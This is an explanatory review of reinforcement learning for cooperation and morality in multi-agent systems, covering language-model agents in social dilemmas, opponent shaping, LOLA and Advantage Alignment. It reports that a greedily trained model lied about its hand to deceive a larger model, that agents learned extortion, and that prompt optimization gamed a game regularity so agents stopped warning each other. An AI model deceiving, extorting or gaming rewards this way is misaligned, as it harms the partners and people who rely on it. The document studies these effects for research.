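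Because the buildings share one supply, one user's choice can also create a dilemma for another. Suppose three buildings want 6 units of energy each and there are 12 units in total. If each takes 4, the shares are equal and nobody over-consumes. But A's user puts comfort first, so A takes 6 and leaves 3 each for B and C. B can now accept the unequal shares or take a fourth unit and push the group over its limit. B's agent asks its user to choose between equity and restraint, which would not conflict if A had taken 4, while A's agent may never ask its user anything because that user got what they wanted.

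Agents can also exploit restraint here, as they exploited kindness in populations of mixed moral types. The less B consumes for the sake of the environment, the more remains for A. B's user may see this as a reason to change their preferences, even though their values have not changed.

A user could set the standard for equity to 0%, so that the agent never treats inequality as a problem. In the chapter on judges, Chaput asks whether users should be allowed to make their agents ignore a value this way, and leaves the question open. Letting users set the priorities avoids imposing one doctrine on everyone, but nothing guarantees that the neighborhood as a whole will find the results acceptable.

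The published tests do not show how serious these problems would be, because only one agent had a user who answered questions. Different preferences would also make the stored Q-values less reliable, because the exploring learners estimated them while all their neighbors learned from the same combined reward. Once those neighbors follow their own users' preferences, the same action can have different effects on equity and over-consumption, but the frozen table is not updated to reflect this.

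Giving votes to residents rather than to moral theories could settle some of these disagreements, but somebody would have to run the vote and decide how much each resident's preferences count. Alcaraz's system considers several stakeholders who may disagree, and its advisors weigh their arguments while supervising a learning agent, so it also needs some authority above the agent.

Agents could negotiate directly instead. Chaput and colleagues give the example of a building that charges its battery at 3 a.m. because demand is usually low then. A neighbor with an urgent need at that hour could ask the building to wait until 4 a.m. This would avoid some conflicts without anyone having to rank values. But the neighbor would have to reveal something about its situation, and the first building would have to trust that the need was real.

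## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Agents built on a language model can ask a neighbor for a favor, which the energy-sharing agents could not do because each of their actions was a list of six numbers. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Researchers turn it into an agent by describing the situation in a prompt and treating its reply as an action.

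### What a pretrained model changes

Most of the agents described so far began with random behavior, and "cooperate" was just one possible output. A language model has already been trained on many descriptions of promises, fairness and betrayal, and probably of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues therefore removed the game's name from their prompts and called the two actions A and B, so that a model could not simply repeat what it had learned about the game from text.

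Acting through text also lets an agent make promises, argue and lie. Training usually leaves the original network frozen and adjusts a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the adapter made up less than 1% of a model with 14 billion parameters. Many methods also penalize the model for drifting too far from its original output. Behavior can still change quickly, and one agent described below began to exploit a much larger model after about 50 updates, each based on a batch of games.

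Language models can know moral concepts without behaving morally. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes tests of leading models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. Even when the prompt gave an explicit moral context, the models often failed to act on it, especially when doing so lowered their own payoff.

### Fine-tuning a model with moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied their earlier moral rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They trained it with PPO in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some versions learned from the game's payoffs, some from the utilitarian reward, some from the duty-based penalty, and another from the payoffs and the penalty combined.

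In one setup, the Gemma model trained against a fixed program that played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In another, it trained against a second language model that was also learning. The researchers calculated the moral rewards with their own formulas and used no human ratings of the model's answers.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness by training it first on the game's payoffs and then on a moral reward. This worked only partly. Adding a moral reward late may therefore produce a less cooperative agent than using it from the start.

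Tit-for-tat never exploits a moral agent that always cooperates, because it reciprocates cooperation on the next move. Training against it gives a model no experience with a partner that keeps defecting, the situation that caused the earlier moral agents the most trouble.

The researchers then tried the trained models in four other two-player games, including the Stag Hunt. Some of the moral behavior carried over, but not when they swapped the labels of the actions or reversed the order of the payoff matrix. If the same label stands for cooperation throughout training, "choose this label" and "choose what helps the other player" earn identical rewards, so training does not favor the moral rule. The failure after the swap suggests that the model had at least partly learned to choose the label. *MoralReason* (2025) makes a similar criticism, that the training and test games are too alike to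 prove that a moral framework generalizes.

Language models can also be trained without trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and a moral one would choose in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, and trains OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate those choices. No opponent took part in the training, so the model could not pick up bad habits from one or learn how others would respond to its conduct.

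Memory may also affect cooperation. Tennant and colleagues showed their models only the previous round. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that pairs of language models cooperated less when they could recall more of a long repeated game, because they increasingly followed the history and tried to minimize risk. A model that cooperates when it sees only the previous round might therefore stop cooperating when it sees the previous hundred.

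### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained models on both sides of three games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In another game, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

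In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values the coins more, so the players must exchange messages to find out. Each player then proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The roles vary from round to round.

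If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five. One earns 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Over many rounds, each player does better by giving up the coins when they hold the lower hand and so value the coins less, if the other does the same.

The agents trained with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. They played games in groups, with the same random events in every game of a group, and GRPO compared each game's return with the average return of the others in its group. A single model played both sides in self-play, but each side's update used only that side's reward.

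After ordinary training, all the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested played greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model's average payoff started above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and drifted down towards it. In Trust-and-Split, the fully trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. They earned 27.5, 45% below the best possible average.

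"Greedier" fits only some of these changes. In the two dividing games, the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play, so they had little cooperation to lose. But the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before they collapsed.

Mutual defection does not depend on self-play with a single model, which is a centralized setup. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two Gemma models independently with PPO, each on its own payoffs. The agents saw only the latest moves and shared nothing else. They also ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1, for the same reason that small networks do.

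Greedy training also produced deception when the partner was easy to fool. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and used little reasoning. The Qwen agent's reward rose while the larger model's fell. In some games the agent held scissors against rock, wrote that scissors beat rock, and told GPT-OSS-120B to claim fewer coins, which it accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another fixed OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

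In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model extracted more than twice the surplus in negotiations that much larger models did, including a version of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Businesses may want agents that bargain this hard. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, two models learning together can settle into degenerate behavior, which is a practical reason to keep the opponent fixed during training. A fixed opponent makes learning easier, but it cannot learn to resist exploitation.

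### Shaping what the other agent learns

Rewarding each agent for the sum of all rewards prevents greedy play, but it makes agents exploitable, as the prosocial weights did earlier. Opponent shaping keeps each agent's selfish reward but changes how the agent learns, so that it accounts for how its actions affect what the others learn to do.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known version, LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its policy against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next update and chooses its own policy so that the update will work in its favor. For agent A, the aim is to maximize

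V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of A's and B's policies, V_A is A's expected return, and Δθ_B is the change B is about to make to θ_B to raise its own return. This change depends on θ_A because A's actions affect what B learns.

In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections, shaping achieves nothing. B loses 1 by cooperating whatever A does, so A cannot change the direction in which B learns. Repetition makes shaping possible. Suppose A cooperates with probability c if B has just cooperated and with probability d if B has just defected, while B pays no attention to A's moves. By cooperating, B still loses 1 now, but it raises the probability that A cooperates in the next round by c − d. A's cooperation is worth 3 to B, or 2.7 after a discount factor of 0.9, so B's net gain from cooperating is

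2.7 × (c − d) − 1

A cooperates with probability c after B cooperates and with probability d after B defects. If c and d are equal, B's gain from cooperating is −1, so B learns to defect. If c = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the gain is 1.16, so B learns to cooperate. The LOLA correction therefore raises c and lowers d, moving A towards tit-for-tat. An ordinary learner would lower both, because it ignores how its policy affects B's learning.

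Foerster and colleagues found that over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average return in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against other learning algorithms. Both agents were learning in these experiments, and the basic method gave each access to the other's parameters. In another version, agents estimated those parameters from each other's behavior and still learned to cooperate in a small grid game.

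When both agents use the method, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The calculation is also far too large for language models. Its complexity grows with the square of the number of parameters, so for a model with two billion parameters it would be on the order of 4 × 10¹⁸.

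Later methods avoid predicting an opponent's learning update. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one of them, M-FOS, in which an agent learns to influence its opponent's learning without an explicit model of that opponent.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient training. The derivation assumes only that the other agent is more likely to choose actions that are better for it. An action's advantage, as before, is how much better it turned out than expected. Agent A replaces its own advantage in the current round with

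A's advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of A's past advantages) × B's advantage

where β sets the strength of the added term. If A's recent rounds have gone well, the sum is positive and training favors actions that help B. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training favors actions that harm B.

For example, take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for A and +3 for B. If A's only earlier round had an advantage of +1, the discounted sum is 0.9 and the total is

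−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 ≈ 0.2

Training then makes A more likely to cooperate in this situation. If the earlier round had an advantage of −1, the total is about −2.2 and training makes cooperation less likely. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that sums such terms over all the other agents and can be used in PPO.

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and trained the model eight times on each game. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Ordinary" agents trained on their own reward, and "sum" agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

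| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two sum agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum agent and ordinary agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and ordinary agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and sum agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The sum agents did best among themselves and worst against a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment agents did somewhat worse among themselves but lost little to greedy agents. They typically punished a greedy proposal and returned to cooperation once the partner did. When the researchers froze them and trained ordinary agents against them, the ordinary agents learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer earned them more.

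Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which lowered the average to 41.6. The other six must have averaged about 46. Training was also hard to reproduce with another model. All three runs that trained Olmo 3 with the settings chosen for Qwen broke down and produced malformed text.

Without the added term, the agents were greedy in every run of all three games, which is good evidence that the term was responsible for the cooperation. Half of the training games were against stored earlier versions of the agent, and without these games the agents became greedy when dividing hats, books and balls. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learned almost nothing without the comparison between games that had the same random events.

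Designers also have to choose β for each game. Piche and colleagues used 0.5, 1 and 2 in their three games. Agents stay greedy if β is too low, but if it is too high, they can exploit the formula by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

This training was more centralized than LOLA's when LOLA estimates its opponent's parameters. The same adapter played both sides, except in games against its earlier versions, and each side's update used the other side's advantages, which are computed from that other side's rewards. To train agents this way, competing companies would have to share reward information. Once trained, each agent needs only its own observations to act.

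### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) at Google found a way to get agents to cooperate without sharing rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained pairs of agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents were small sequence models, which process the whole history of a game as a language model processes text, but they were not pretrained on human language.

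Each agent played half of its games against the other learner and half against simple fixed programs with randomly drawn responses to the previous round. Nobody told the agents which partner they faced. Each learned from its own observations and rewards, using either standard actor-critic training or a new method that also predicts how a game will continue. Both methods led to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately:

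1. Facing many different programs taught an agent to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. This made the agent open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to push it into cooperating while keeping an unfair share of the rewards.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

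Cooperation disappeared when the agents trained only with each other. It also disappeared when the agents were told who their partner was, because they then had no need to adapt during the game. Under this explanation, agents have no reason to try to influence a partner that does not adapt.

The result seems to conflict with the findings of Piche and colleagues, whose agents, without the added term, stayed greedy against their own earlier versions. Earlier versions of one model are probably much more alike than randomly chosen programs, and ten rounds leave less time to influence a partner than 100. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to work for large language models, which already adapt to their prompts, but their experiments do not test this. A designer must also still supply the pool of partners.

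### Why reciprocity is not moral motivation

Foerster and colleagues write that their LOLA agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest". Such an agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection because this makes the other agent more useful to it. If agent B has a broken arm and can neither repay help nor retaliate, a LOLA agent A gains nothing by shaping B's behavior and has no reason to give B an apple. A moral reward can still favor helping B.

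Reciprocal agents can also take advantage of partners that never retaliate. When dividing hats, books and balls with programs that always cooperated, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 points per round and the programs earned 103. Pure tit-for-tat would have fully reciprocated the programs' cooperation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues showed most directly that shaping can harm or help the other agent, depending on the game. They paired an ordinary learner with a "shaper", both based on the same small Gemma model. The learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running tally of past outcomes, so it could learn how its conduct changed the other model over time. It saw the learner's moves but not its parameters. The shaper was maximizing its own reward in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other competitive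 games, it steered the learner into outcomes that it could exploit. In the Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it steered the learner towards outcomes that were better for both.

Reciprocity provides protection against exploitation, which the earlier utilitarian and kind agents lacked. A designer could want both properties, but a test that rewards cooperation cannot distinguish between them.

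*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) introduces a game in which helping a partner can lower an agent's own payoff while raising the pair's total. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, the other agent must give up a local task worth 0.35 and pay a fee, after which it can post a warning. In one test, the partner followed a script that guaranteed success if the tested model paid for the information. Success was worth 1 in total, and the tested model received a share of it. With a fee of 0.1, helping reduced the model's own payoff if its share was below 0.45, although the pair always gained.

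The models did not learn during this test, and nearly all of their answers showed that they understood the payoffs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped in almost every case where its share made helping profitable, and almost never otherwise. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where it would lose by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. In some of their stated reasons, the Claude models acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Helping for that reason is closer to moral motivation than reciprocity is, because the scripted partner could not reward or punish them.

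However, Fable's helpfulness depended heavily on the setting. In the full game, where both agents made their own choices, Fable paid for the information in only 5.6% of cases when the fee was 0.15, and the team never succeeded at any fee.

Malenfant also tested optimization that rewards only the result. An automatic method rewrote the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game score, without changing the model's weights. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimized prompt relied on a regularity in the game: the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this regularity, team success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. The agents had stopped warning each other, so they had no other way to avoid the unsafe option. Malenfant's alternative replays the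 same game with and without the request for information and credits a warning according to how much it improves the outcome. With that method, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 kept paying for information and warning each other even when the regularity changed.
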